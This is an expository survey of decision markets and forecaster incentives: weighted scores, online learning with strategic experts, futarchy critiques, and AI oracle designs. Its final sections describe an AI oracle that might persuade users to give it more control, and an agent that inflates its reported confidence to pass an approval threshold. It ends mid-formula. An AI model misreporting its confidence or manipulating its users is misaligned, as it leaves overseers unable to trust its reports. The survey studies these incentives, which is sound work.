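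When only the favourite paid, a group's holdings in the two urns also differed by an average of 89 shares out of about 145. With the random draw and weighted payouts, the difference was 25, close to the 21 when both urns paid. The experiment was a mild test, however, because no payout was more than four times the lowest possible payout in an ordinary market. Participants also forfeited any money they had not spent by the end of a round, so they had little reason to avoid shares that would probably become worthless.

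### Capped payments

A creator who cannot find an insurer might cap each trader's payout. Suppose the energy company caps it at 10 units and chooses the better-looking investment with probability 90 percent. An expert honestly lowers solar's probability of profit from 2/3 to 1/3, which makes wind look better. Without the cap, the expert's shares would pay 13.3 if the company chose solar and it made a loss, which happens with probability 1/15. With the cap they pay 10, so their expected payout is 0.67. The expert paid 0.67 for them and therefore expects no profit.

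If the expert stops buying when solar is just above wind's 40 percent, solar remains the favourite. A winning share pays only 1.11, the cap has no effect, and the expert expects a profit of 0.21. The expert therefore has an incentive to leave the correction unfinished, and the company will probably make the worse investment.

A better-designed cap cannot avoid this, because Chen and colleagues proved that forecasters will be honest only if payments vary inversely with the probability of the action.

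### Forecasters who dislike risk

Risk aversion can make forecasters misreport even when no decision depends on the forecast. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) describes an analyst who believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success and is scored by a quadratic rule with a maximum of 100. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50 percent earns 75 either way, so a sufficiently risk-averse analyst prefers it.

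In a decision market, the forecaster's risk also depends on which action is likely to be taken. Suppose the solar expert is mildly risk-averse and would pay 0.05 units to avoid an even bet of 1 unit. In the exponential utility function that Liu and Saona use, −e^(−θz) for a profit of z, this corresponds to θ = 0.1. Suppose also that the company again chooses the favourite with 90 percent probability. For each option, the table gives the guaranteed payment that the expert would find equally attractive.

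| Report on solar | Chance of solar | Expected profit | Value to this expert, weighted scores | Value to this expert, shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 33% | 10% | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| False, just above 40% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A risk-neutral expert would report honestly, but this expert gains by keeping solar the favourite, because the score is then almost certain to count and its weight is small. With shares, completing the honest trade is worse than not trading, because limiting the trader's largest loss also makes a loss much more likely. ElKashef found no link between participants' risk aversion and how they traded, but looked for one only in ordinary prediction markets, where nobody could influence which shares would count.

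If the company knew an expert's utility function, it could pay an amount whose utility equals the weighted score. But it will rarely know this, and a market may contain many experts with different attitudes to risk. Liu and Saona show that, except when an expert reports complete certainty, a payment rule that works for every value of θ can only ignore the report or pay one fixed amount if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and a lower one if it does not. The company would learn that solar and wind will each probably make a loss, but not which is more likely to make a profit. Liu and Saona cite Nicolas Lambert's result that a company can obtain exact probabilities by randomizing over fixed prizes.

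### Paying in chances of a prize

The method converts the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who prefers the prize to nothing wants the highest possible chance of winning it, whatever their attitude to risk. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) relies on the same fact to have many forecasters compete for a single prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013), the forecaster wins the larger of two prizes if the forecast's error is smaller than a randomly drawn number.

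This can also work for decisions. Suppose the company fixes a minimum probability m for every action before it hears any forecasts. After taking action a, it gives a single expert a chance of winning equal to

(m/R(a)) × [1 − (p − x)²]

where p is the reported chance of profit, and x is 1 for a profit and 0 for a loss. The factor m keeps the result from exceeding 1. Before the draw, the expert's overall chance of winning is m times the sum of the expected scores for all the actions. It does not depend on R, so even a very cautious expert has no reason to influence the decision.

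The drawback is that m also multiplies the reward for accuracy. With a prize of $10,000, the expert in the energy example has these chances.

| Minimum probability m | Chance of winning with an honest report | Expected loss from claiming that wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | $800 |
| 5% | 7.7% | $80 |
| 1% | 1.5% | $16 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | $1.60 |

The prize keeps risk aversion from affecting honesty, but the reward shrinks as it did when the company scaled down its cash payments to fit a budget.

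A sequence of traders makes the stakes smaller still. In *Subsidized Prediction Markets for Risk Averse Traders*, Dimitrov, Sami and Epelman (2009) designed a randomized prediction market in which myopic traders with any degree of risk aversion do best by reporting honestly. However, the expected reward, relative to the value of a trader's information, falls exponentially with the number of traders. They proved that every mechanism with the same guarantee and a few other natural features of a market must sometimes give a trader an exponentially small reward. The guarantee is very demanding because it covers even people who would take one cent for certain over a 99 percent chance of a million dollars. A market designed for a narrower range of attitudes might do better. In a decision market, any such reduction would come on top of the factor m.

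Experiments have also produced mixed evidence on whether people respond to chances of a prize as the theory assumes. Hossain and Okui found that participants reported probabilities closer to the truth when rewarded with chances of a prize than under the quadratic score. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found that telling participants more about the incentives made their reports less truthful, and that false reports tended towards the centre of the scale. When participants chose among the available pairs of prize chances without stating a belief, most failed to choose the pair that is best according to the theory. In an earlier version, *Belief Elicitation* (2020), more than 40 percent of reports were false when participants had clear information about the incentives, and only 15 percent of participants consistently told the truth.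 Participants were most truthful when the experimenters withheld the numerical details of the incentives. A company could also withhold these details, but its forecasters would then have to trust its claim that honest reporting is in their interest.

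## Repeated decisions and strategic experts (2020 to 2025)

Forecasters may care less about the payment for one forecast than about being consulted again. This can give them a reason to lie even when their forecasts don't influence any decision. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers in online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies predictions made one round at a time, looked for ways to keep such forecasters honest. They first divided scores by probabilities, as decision markets do, and later found that this was often unnecessary.

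### Choosing whom to ask

*On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) gives the example of an agency that hires one forecaster for each event and pays a flat fee of, say, $1,000. The forecaster starts researching the event only after getting the job, and the agency gets no forecasts from the others. Because the fee is the same for good and bad forecasts, the forecaster's only reason to be accurate is that it may help them get the next job.

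The agency picks the forecaster at random, with probabilities that depend on past accuracy. Because the draw is over experts rather than actions, it doesn't affect whether it rains, and the agency misses only what the other experts would have said. In a decision market, by contrast, every forecast is public, and the decision maker misses the outcomes of the actions not taken.

Suppose there are K experts and T rounds, and the loss in each round is the squared error of the forecast, which lies between 0 and 1. The agency's regret is

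(expected total loss of the forecasts it used) − (total loss of the best single expert)

where the best expert is the one with the lowest total loss over all T rounds, which the agency can know only afterwards. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is worth little if the best expert has been lying, since the agency would then be matching false reports. It needs an algorithm that has low regret and also keeps the experts honest.

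### An update that is linear in the loss

Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) showed in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that a proper scoring rule is not enough to keep myopic experts honest. Myopic experts in this setting care only about the probability of being chosen in the next round.

The standard multiplicative weights algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by 1 − ηℓ after every round, where ℓ is the expert's loss and η is a learning rate, then divides by the total so that the weights become probabilities. Suppose three experts have equal weights and η is 0.5. Two report that rain is impossible, while the third thinks the chance is 50 percent. The third maximizes its expected weight by reporting about 53 percent. If it rains, the other two lose half their weight, so the weight the third keeps is a larger share of the total. Accuracy is therefore worth more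 to the third expert when it rains, so it gains by slightly overstating the chance of rain.

To remove this incentive, Freeman and colleagues adapted a betting scheme that Nicolas Lambert and others had proposed in 2008. Each expert stakes a fraction η of their current share, and experts with below-average losses win from those with above-average losses. If w_i is the share of expert i, the Weighted-Score Update (WSU) is

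new w_i = w_i [1 − η(ℓ_i − L)]

where L = Σ w_j ℓ_j is the average loss, weighted by the shares. The shares always add up to 1, so there is no need to divide by a total. The loss ℓ_i appears twice, once directly and once inside L, and its combined effect on the new share is −ηw_i(1 − w_i)ℓ_i. The multiplier is negative and does not depend on the report or the outcome. An expert who wants the highest expected share therefore wants the lowest expected loss, and gets it by reporting honestly.

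When every expert reports in every round, Freeman and colleagues proved that the regret of WSU is at most 2√(T ln K). No algorithm can improve on this rate of growth for losses in general, even with experts who are honest anyway. (For squared error in particular, other algorithms do better if the experts are honest.)

### When only one expert reports

The agency in the example hears from only one expert per round, so it cannot compute the other losses. WSU-UX, where UX stands for uniform exploration, estimates them:

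1. Give each expert an equal share, 1/K.
2. In each round, mix the shares with a small amount γ of equal chances, so that expert i has probability e_i = (1 − γ)w_i + γ/K. Draw one expert with these probabilities.
3. Observe that expert's forecast and the outcome. Estimate the expert's loss as ℓ_i/e_i and everyone else's as zero.
4. Apply the WSU formula to the estimated losses.

Inverse propensity weighting makes the estimates right on average. Suppose two experts have shares of 90 and 10 percent, with η = 0.05 and γ = 0.2. Their probabilities of being drawn are 82 and 18 percent. If both would have a loss of 0.5, the less trusted expert's share falls from 10 to 8.75 percent when that expert is drawn and rises to 10.27 percent when the other is. Weighted by the draw probabilities, the average is exactly 10 percent, as it should be for two equally good forecasts.

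The forced exploration in step 2 keeps the estimated losses below K/γ. Without that limit, a single bad forecast from a rarely chosen expert could push that expert's share below zero. Exploration does not affect honesty, because it gives every expert an equal chance regardless of what they report.

Freeman and colleagues showed that the regret is at most

γT + ηKT/γ + (ln K)/η + 2ηKT

The first term comes from consulting experts at random. The second comes from the large weights, which make the estimated losses of a rarely chosen expert very erratic. The third comes from learning slowly. Reducing γ lowers the first term and raises the second, and reducing η lowers the second and raises the third. The best choice of γ and η gives a bound of 2(4T)^(2/3)(K ln K)^(1/3). To halve the guaranteed average regret, the agency needs eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many when everybody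 reports.

The algorithm did better than this when Freeman and colleagues tested it on forecasts of American football games from a contest run by FiveThirtyEight. Of the 15,702 people who took part in the 2018–19 season, only 302 forecast all 267 games, and the researchers drew groups of experts from these. WSU-UX had only slightly higher regret than EXP3, a bandit algorithm by Auer and colleagues. EXP3's regret grows with the square root of T, but it does not guarantee honesty. The contestants made their forecasts before the researchers ran the algorithms, so the test could not show whether people would misreport under EXP3 or report honestly under WSU-UX.

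### Does exact honesty cost anything?

Despite the good results on football, it was unclear whether the T^(2/3) bound reflected a real limitation of WSU-UX or just a loose proof. Mortazavi and colleagues proved that the limitation is real. For any permitted choice of η and γ, and for large enough T, some sequence of losses makes the regret grow at least as fast as T^(2/3).

Their main sequence has two experts. During the first hundredth of the rounds, expert 1 has a loss of 1 every time and expert 2 has none. After that they change places, so expert 1 is much the better choice overall. By the middle of the first phase, expert 1's share is close to zero, and the algorithm consults this expert almost only through forced exploration. Each time it does, it multiplies the loss by nearly 2/γ. Expert 1 later recovers, but the regret is by then at least

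c₁/η + c₂ηKT/γ + c₃γT

for some positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. If the three terms are multiplied together, η and γ cancel and leave a constant times T². At least one of the terms must therefore be of order T^(2/3), however the agency sets the two parameters.

This is a result about one algorithm, and Mortazavi and colleagues said explicitly that a different honest algorithm might do better. They considered WSU-UX a natural candidate because the requirement of exact honesty leaves little freedom in the design. (They also mention a 2021 result by Rafael Frongillo and others that Hedge, a close relative of multiplicative weights, is at least approximately truthful.)

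Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, found several algorithms that do better. The simplest is a version of WSU-UX that multiplies an expert's loss by 1 − η/e_i before dividing it by e_i. In the example above, this reduces the recorded loss by 6 percent for the trusted expert and by 28 percent for the less trusted one. The discount lowers a rarely chosen expert's estimated loss, on average, by just enough to offset the harm from how erratic those loss estimates are, and regret falls to the order of √(KT log K).

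The discount biases the estimates, which in a decision market could give forecasters a reason to lie. Here, the agency fixes e_i before the expert reports, so the discount is a known constant. The new share is still linear in the loss, and the expert still does best by reporting honestly.

Their second algorithm, LB-Prod, doesn't divide by probabilities. If the agency draws expert A and A's loss is ℓ, the algorithm moves ηw_Aℓ from A's share into a pot, then divides the pot among all the experts, including A, in proportion to the squares of their shares. In the example, a loss of 0.5 lowers the less trusted expert's share from 10 to 9.75 percent, instead of to 8.75. No single loss can change a share by more than a fraction η of its value, so shares never reach zero and the algorithm needs no forced exploration.

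The table shows the guaranteed average regret per round with ten experts. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 50 percent has an average loss of 0.25.

| Rounds | WSU, everyone reports | WSU-UX, one expert reports | LB-Prod, one expert reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 1 million | 0.0030 | 0.14 | 0.033 |
| 100 million | 0.00030 | 0.031 | 0.0038 |

A third algorithm, TS-Prod, has regret of order √(KT), the best possible rate even when experts are always honest. If each expert's losses come from a fixed distribution and one expert is clearly best, the algorithm's regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Ensuring that myopic experts are exactly honest therefore does not make regret grow faster.

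A decision market cannot drop the weights in the same way. In the agency's problem, the draw comes before the report, so experts cannot influence whether the agency will check their reports. Honesty follows from the linear update, and the weights only help the agency estimate losses. In a decision market, the reports come first and determine the draw probabilities, so honesty still requires the weights. A decision maker who fixed the probabilities before hearing any forecasts could pay unweighted scores, but the forecasts would have no influence on the decision.

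### Experts who look further ahead

All of these algorithms assume that experts care only about the next round. Freeman and colleagues gave an example in which an expert who looks two rounds ahead can gain by misreporting to WSU. In the example, two experts have equal shares. The first believes that two events have chances of 70 and 60 percent, and the second reports 40 percent and zero. With η at 0.5, the first expert does best by reporting about 69.4 percent for the first event.

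The lie works because the amount an expert can win in a round is proportional to w(1 − w), which is largest when the two shares are equal. An expert who expects to win the second round therefore wants its share to stay close to one half in the first, and will accept a slightly higher expected loss to keep it there. The expert gains only about four millionths of the total share this way. Freeman and colleagues designed another algorithm, ELF-X, for far-sighted experts. They proved that it keeps such experts honest but could not prove that it has no regret, and its regret on the football data was higher than WSU's. They concluded that WSU is probably still the better choice in practice.

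Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, proved both properties for a related algorithm, FPL-ELF. When every expert reports, it chooses whom to rely on as follows:

1. For each past event, draw one expert with equal chances.
2. Give that expert a penalty point with probability 1/2 + ℓ/4, where ℓ is the expert's loss on that event.
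3. Rely on the expert with the fewest penalty points, breaking ties at random.

A forecast affects only the lottery for its own event, and an expert always prefers a lower chance of a penalty. That chance is linear in the loss, so an honest forecast minimizes it. The algorithm redraws every lottery in each round, so any past event could decide the winner, and no expert is ever so far ahead or behind that accuracy stops mattering.

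The algorithm's regret is of order √(TK) log T. The best possible rate without strategic experts is √(T log K), so the algorithm is much less efficient when there are many experts. This is because it uses only one expert's loss from each event. Giving every expert an independent chance of a penalty would use more of the data, but Komiyama and colleagues proved that this version no longer guarantees honesty.

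If the agency hears only one expert per round, the algorithm explores in each round with probability (K/T)^(1/3), choosing an expert uniformly at random, and learns only from those rounds. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, it explores about 1,000 times. Its regret with far-sighted experts is of order T^(2/3)K^(1/3) log T, the slower rate that Zimmert and Marinov eliminated for myopic experts. Komiyama and colleagues suspect that no exactly truthful algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3), but they have no proof. If the agency can hire a second, randomly chosen expert in each round and learn from that expert's forecast, the regret falls to order √(TK) log T.

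The honesty guarantee also requires each expert to believe that the rounds are independent, including what the other experts will report. Suppose an expert thinks that a rival who does badly in the first round will do badly in every later one, and that a rival who does well will be unbeatable. The expert can then win only if the rival starts badly, so the best first report is the one that would do well in that case, which may not be the honest one. Independence is a demanding assumption because real forecasters often learn about each other.

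### Learning programs in a decision market

In Wang and Pfeiffer's simulations, the decision maker randomized over actions, choosing the urn that looked better 90 percent of the time. There were two urns, and the decision maker judged them using forecasts from programs that had each seen one ball. A red urn contained two-thirds red balls, and a blue urn one-third. The programs received the weighted net score, based on the logarithmic rule. They started with random rules for turning balls and earlier forecasts into new forecasts, then adjusted those rules in whatever direction raised their scores.

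With 3, 5, 9 or 15 programs, the rules converged to those that follow from probability theory. Wang and Pfeiffer compared each group with a single program that saw all the balls. The final forecasts and the number of red urns chosen were almost the same. The single program needed more training as the number of balls grew, but the groups needed about the same amount whatever their size. A group could therefore learn as well as the single program without any member revealing which ball it had seen.

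They also tried a decision maker who always chose the better-looking urn and gave unweighted scores. In this setup, a single program sometimes learned to lie. After seeing a red ball from one urn, it would understate the other urn's chances so that the decision maker chose the urn it had information about. In most runs, it learned to report honestly, even though lying would have earned a higher score.

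Wang and Pfeiffer attribute this to the way the programs learned. Suppose each urn starts with a 50 percent chance of being red, and the program is shown a blue ball from the first, which lowers that urn's chance to 33 percent. The program's correction is scored only if the decision maker chooses the first urn, so the program must also push the forecast for the second urn below 33 percent. If it does, its expected gain is about 0.057. If it stops at 40 percent, the decision maker still chooses the second urn and the program's expected loss is about 0.020. Because small lies lower the expected score, a program that improves by small steps never reaches the larger lie that would raise it.

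When three programs forecast under the same deterministic rule, the first learned to overstate both urns' chances, and the other two corrected its forecasts. The final forecasts were about as accurate as with the random draw, but the first program earned most of the reward. With the random draw and weighted scores, the three programs earned similar amounts.

These results are encouraging for weighted scores, but the test was easy, with only two actions, independent balls, and no weight larger than 10. The deterministic rule may also look safer than it is, because programs with a better search method, or people who have thought about the incentives, could find the large lies that these programs missed.

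### Experiments with people

Evidence about human forecasters is limited. In ElKashef's experiment with weighted share payouts, the largest weight was 4. There seems to be no laboratory test of how people respond to weights of 20 or 100.

A larger trial used a decision market to choose which scientific studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2024), by Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 published online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the researchers would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 chosen at random from the 17 in between. Every study therefore had some chance of selection, as full support requires. Each of the 17 had a 2 in 17 chance, so its weight would be 8.5, compared with 1 for each of the others.

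Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83 percent replicated, compared with 33 percent of the 12 with the lowest, so the prices clearly contained useful information. But Holzmeister and colleagues were testing whether such a market could select studies. They did not compare weighted payments with unweighted ones, so their results can't show that weighting makes traders more honest. The design also avoids the hardest part of most decisions, because repeating a study that will probably fail is still informative, whereas a company that makes a bad investment to keep forecasts honest loses money.

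## Proposals to randomize real conditional markets and AI forecasts (2017 to 2026)

Most people who propose randomizing real conditional markets worry that even honest traders can produce a misleading price. When a market refunds all its bets unless someone takes the action, the price estimates the outcome in circumstances where someone would choose that action, and those circumstances may also affect the outcome.

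### Conditional and causal prices

In a 2022 market, traders bet on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, calculated implied chances of 18 percent with a no-fly zone and 5.4 percent without one. A no-fly zone could well start a wider war, but part of the difference may come from what declaring one reveals about leaders, who may also be more aggressive in other ways, such as sending in tanks.

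A made-up example shows how large the error can be. The directors of a company are deciding whether to build a solar plant, and traders bet on whether the company will make a profit this year. Good and bad times are equally likely. The directors will learn which before they decide, but the traders will not. Building the plant would lower the chance of a profit by 5 percentage points in both good and bad times.

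| | Chance that the directors build | Chance of profit if they build | Chance of profit if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good times | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| Bad times | 10% | 30% | 35% |

If the directors build, there is a 90 percent chance that times are good, so the price in the "build" market is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66 percent. The price in the other market is 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 35 = 39 percent. Comparing the prices, building seems to raise the chance of a profit by 27 points, but it actually lowers it by 5. No trader has lied, and one who bet on the true effect would lose money.

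Let X stand for the circumstances, R(a, X) for the probability of taking action a in those circumstances, and μ(a, X) for the chance of a profit that follows. With refunds, the price for action a is

E[R(a, X) μ(a, X)] / E[R(a, X)]

where E is the average over all circumstances. Now suppose the directors really do draw lots, with a 90 percent chance of building in good times and 10 percent in bad. If a winning share pays 1/R(a, X) and nobody gets a refund, the price becomes

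E[R(a, X) μ(a, X) / R(a, X)] = E[μ(a, X)]

This is 50 percent for building and 55 percent for not building, which is the correct difference.

The result requires that, once the circumstances have set the draw's probabilities, the draw is independent of everything else that affects the outcome. Each payout must also be divided by the probability that applied in that case. If the company instead divided every payout by 50 percent, the overall chance of building, the prices would go back to 66 and 39. If there is no draw, and 90 percent is only how often the directors choose to build the plant in good times, then the probability in each case is 0 or 1 and no weighting can correct the prices.

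### Hanson, Dynomight and the two coins

Hanson calls the difference between the two kinds of price "decision selection bias", and dates his first talk on it to 1999. In a 2006 article that he quotes in *Decision Selection Bias*, he imagined a decision maker who commits to rolling two dice and, on a double one, flipping a coin to decide whether to change policy. Prices that apply only after a double one would then show the effect of the change. But he prefers less demanding remedies. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices and before the decision. He proposes letting people who have the decision maker's information trade, and announcing the moment of decision just before it comes.

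Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025) replies that handing the decision to the market does not remove the bias. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. Traders buy shares in each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When the market closes, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bought the other. A trader who expects B's type to be revealed before then should pay nearly $1 for a share in it, because if B always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

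Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold, a play-money betting site, and revealed coin B's nature 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed coin B to about 90 percent. Prices were accurate after the announcement, so the final choice of coin was sound. Dynomight then described a version in which the market might close on any day, before or after the announcement. Hanson accepts that early prices are badly biased in both versions and suggests holding a separate market just before each possible decision, with waiting as a third option.

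Weighting also corrects the early prices. Suppose the organizer flips the favourite with probability 90 percent and the other coin with probability 10 percent, and divides each payout by the probability of flipping that coin. If coin B is the favourite, a share in it is worth 0.59 × 0.9 × $1/0.9 = $0.59 before the announcement.

Dynomight also proves that no payout formula makes traders bid their true beliefs if the organizer always cancels the bets when the final price is below some threshold. The proof is essentially the one that Chen and colleagues gave in 2011 for actions with no chance of being taken. The solution is also the same, and Dynomight had described it in 2022 as "bet re-weighting", using the example of a blogger who uses a market to decide which appeals from banned commenters to read. The blogger reads every appeal with a final price above 25 percent. If the price is lower,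 the blogger reads the appeal with a 1 in 10 chance and all the stakes are multiplied by ten, which is the weight 1/R(a).

### Counting only the random cases

A simpler scheme avoids weights that vary from case to case. In Dynomight's version, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker does whatever it likes, including following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the decision maker flips a coin to decide. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on the circumstances, the prices in the solar plant example would be the correct 50 and 55 percent.

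Suppose an even draw among K actions settles a share ε of cases, and only those cases count. Each action then counts with probability ε/K, so the organizer has to multiply the stakes by K/ε to keep the expected reward the same as in the weighted scheme. For Dynomight's die, that factor is 40. The alternative is to count every case and divide the score by R(a), the total probability that action a is selected, whether by the draw or by the decision maker.

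The table compares the two schemes for the energy company that chooses between solar and wind and leaves 10 percent of decisions to a coin flip. The company therefore has a 95 percent chance of choosing the favourite and a 5 percent chance of choosing the other investment. The forecasters are the expert whose bad news makes wind the favourite and the colleague whose good news makes solar the favourite. Both expect 2/9 under either scheme.

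| | Every case weighted: payment if solar is chosen | Standard deviation | Random cases only: payment if the case counts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news about solar | ±13.3 | 3.0 | ±13.3 | 3.0 |
| Good news about solar | ±0.70 | 0.65 | ±13.3 | 3.0 |

The bearer of bad news is no worse off under the simpler scheme, because the company would choose solar only by coin flip anyway. The bearer of good news faces much more risk. In general, if the company has taken action a, the chance that the random draw selected it is (ε/K)/R(a). The average payment under the simpler scheme, given the action and the outcome, is therefore

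[(ε/K)/R(a)] × (K/ε) × s = s/R(a)

where s is the unweighted score. Weighting every case pays this average directly, so it removes the luck in how the action came to be chosen, and its variance is never higher.

The simpler scheme makes fewer demands on the decision maker, who never has to state a probability for the other cases and can change their mind at any time. To weight every case, the decision maker has to record their favourite action before the draw. The draw can also give some actions a higher chance than others. A participant in the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* suggests giving a smaller chance to an option that looks terrible from the start, which is safe as long as the prices don't affect that chance.

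Hanson thinks that adopting policies at random would be expensive, so he proposes randomly rejecting 5 percent of the changes that the market would otherwise have approved. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens without a change. A commenter asks whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random, and the solar plant example supports this point. If the directors cancel 5 percent of the plants they meant to build, the "don't build" price rises only from 39 to about 40.5 percent. If that price is conditional on a random cancellation, however, it is 71 percent, because most of the cancelled plants were planned in good times. The "build" price is still 66 percent, so the difference is the correct 5 points. The comparison applies only to cases in which the directors would have built, but those are the cases in which they need the advice.

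None of this works for decisions that nobody can randomize. For elections, such as the one in Hanson's original example, he suggests a market whose bets count only if the vote is very close, since the winner is then nearly random. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a narrow result may have effects of its own. If one candidate's supporters would riot after a narrow defeat, the market could make the other candidate look dangerous.

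### The case against randomizing

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, the most sustained criticism of these proposals, argues that a market can be biased without any outside source of information. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze bull for Times Square, which would be a waste of money. If traders believe the market would approve the bull only in prosperous times, they will bid up the price conditional on approval, and the high price will get the bull approved. Anyone who bets on the bull's true effect loses money, so the belief sustains itself.

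The essay then considers making a small share ε of decisions at random and finds that this weakens the link between approval and prosperity only by a factor of 1 − ε. That is correct for ordinary payouts. In the solar plant example, making 5 percent of decisions by coin flip reduces the false benefit of building from 27 points to about 25. But the calculation leaves out the weights. When payouts are divided by R(a), traders' beliefs about the bull still affect its chance of approval, but that chance cancels out of their expected earnings, so the price shows the true effect however small ε is.

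The essay argues that if bets count only in the randomly decided cases, decision makers will still act on the prices in the other cases, which gives manipulators a reason to distort them. Honest traders have no reason to consider those cases, because their bets are refunded. In the essay's example, the worse of two contractors, Pork, Inc., bets on itself to win a government contract. Officials decide 1 percent of cases by coin flip, and in the rest they choose the bidder with the higher market price 80 percent of the time. Pork risks its money only in the 0.5 percent of cases where the coin flip picks it, and it wins the contract because of its price in 79.2 percent. It would break even on average if it lost about 158 times the value of the contract each time the coin flip picked it.

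This overstates the problem if the sponsor raises the stakes in proportion, as defenders of the scheme propose. With stakes 100 times larger, Pork has to risk 100 times as much to move the price by the same amount, so its expected cost is the same as if every bet counted. But it is hard to find honest traders who will put up equally large sums for bets that are almost always refunded.

The essay concludes that no payout structure can both reward causal knowledge and allow anyone to act on it. The mechanism of Chen and colleagues does both, though it requires some bad decisions and large payments. It also assumes that forecasters care only about their scores, whereas Pork cares about the contract.

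### Trials and working markets

The coin market had no random draw, and neither did Manifold's other well-known trial, in which traders played rock-paper-scissors against a user called Tumbles. In each round, the traders played the move with the highest price, and the site refunded bets on the other two. The traders won 4–3, but a player who moved at random would win such a match half the time.

The *Parasitic* essay's evidence from Ford is also weak. In the mid-2000s, employees bet on whether new car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Traders greatly overrated the features with low prices, perhaps because they thought Ford would test an unpromising feature only if it knew something in its favour. But the markets included features that Ford never showed to customers, and Ford may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them, which would also distort the figures.

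A few markets have forecast the results of randomized experiments, which gives their prices a causal interpretation. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes markets on its author's self-experiments. The markets on the two completed experiments, a time-management method and vitamin D, earned logarithmic scores of −0.326 and −0.333. The author admits that the calculation behind the title is very bad statistical practice. Dynomight proposed a much larger version, in which a funder would open markets on a hundred expensive trials, run a random 5 percent of them, and use the prices to choose another 10 percent. Holzmeister and colleagues seem to have come closest to this with their replication market, where they chose 2 of the 26 studies at random.

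As of October 2026, decision markets with real money governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs (organizations that manage shared funds through blockchain software), according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes the usual design, in which traders set one price for the organization's token if a proposal passes and another if it fails, and the proposal passes if the first price is higher. None of these markets appears to make any of its decisions at random.

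Markets that let anyone submit a proposal have a good reason not to approve proposals at random. Suppose a DAO with $1 million decides 1 percent of proposals by coin flip. A proposal to pay the entire treasury to its author is then worth $5,000 to the author on average, however low its market price. Reviewers could screen out such proposals, but then the market would no longer work without human oversight. Randomly rejecting approved proposals, as Hanson suggests, avoids this problem.

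### An oracle whose answer nobody reads

Some AI researchers reached a similar scheme while working on a different problem. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a powerful AI system that can only answer questions. Such an oracle could still influence the world through its answers, for example by choosing forecasts that come true because people believe them, or by persuading its users to give it more control.

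Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer o about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, a random "erasure event" E hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and pays the oracle a proper score S(F, o).
3. Otherwise the oracle receives nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

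The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it has no reason to influence its readers. Its best answer is E(F | E), the expected value of F given the event E that the answer stays hidden. This scheme counts only the random cases, with "read the answer" and "hide the answer" as the two actions. The score needs no weight because the answer cannot change the chance that it is hidden.

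A forecast that would be accurate if nobody read it may be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its basic profit. If people saw it, the company earned 70 percent of its basic profit plus 60 percent of the prediction. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, but it remained wrong when people saw them. For a company with a basic profit of 6, it would predict 6, and the company would earn 7.8 if people saw the prediction. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the design is meant to prevent such self-fulfilling forecasts.

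Advice about actions again requires exploration. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the oracle's opinion of a medical treatment is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when an erasure occurs. After an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. For choosing a research project, they suggest an oracle limited to a short list of answers. The funder pays for both the project the oracle recommends and one drawn at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its recommendation turns out.

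*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. This wastes no real answers, but it requires control over how the forecaster thinks, which a company does not have over the experts it pays.

### When the adviser wants a particular decision

The counterfactual oracle has nothing to gain when people act on its answer. Many AI systems do. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* studies an agent that reports how confident it is that a task will succeed, and may proceed only if its report is high enough. Training rewards it both for accurate confidence and for completing approved tasks. If p is its true confidence and t the threshold, the agent does best by reporting t whenever

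(value of approval) > (weight on accuracy) × (t − p)²

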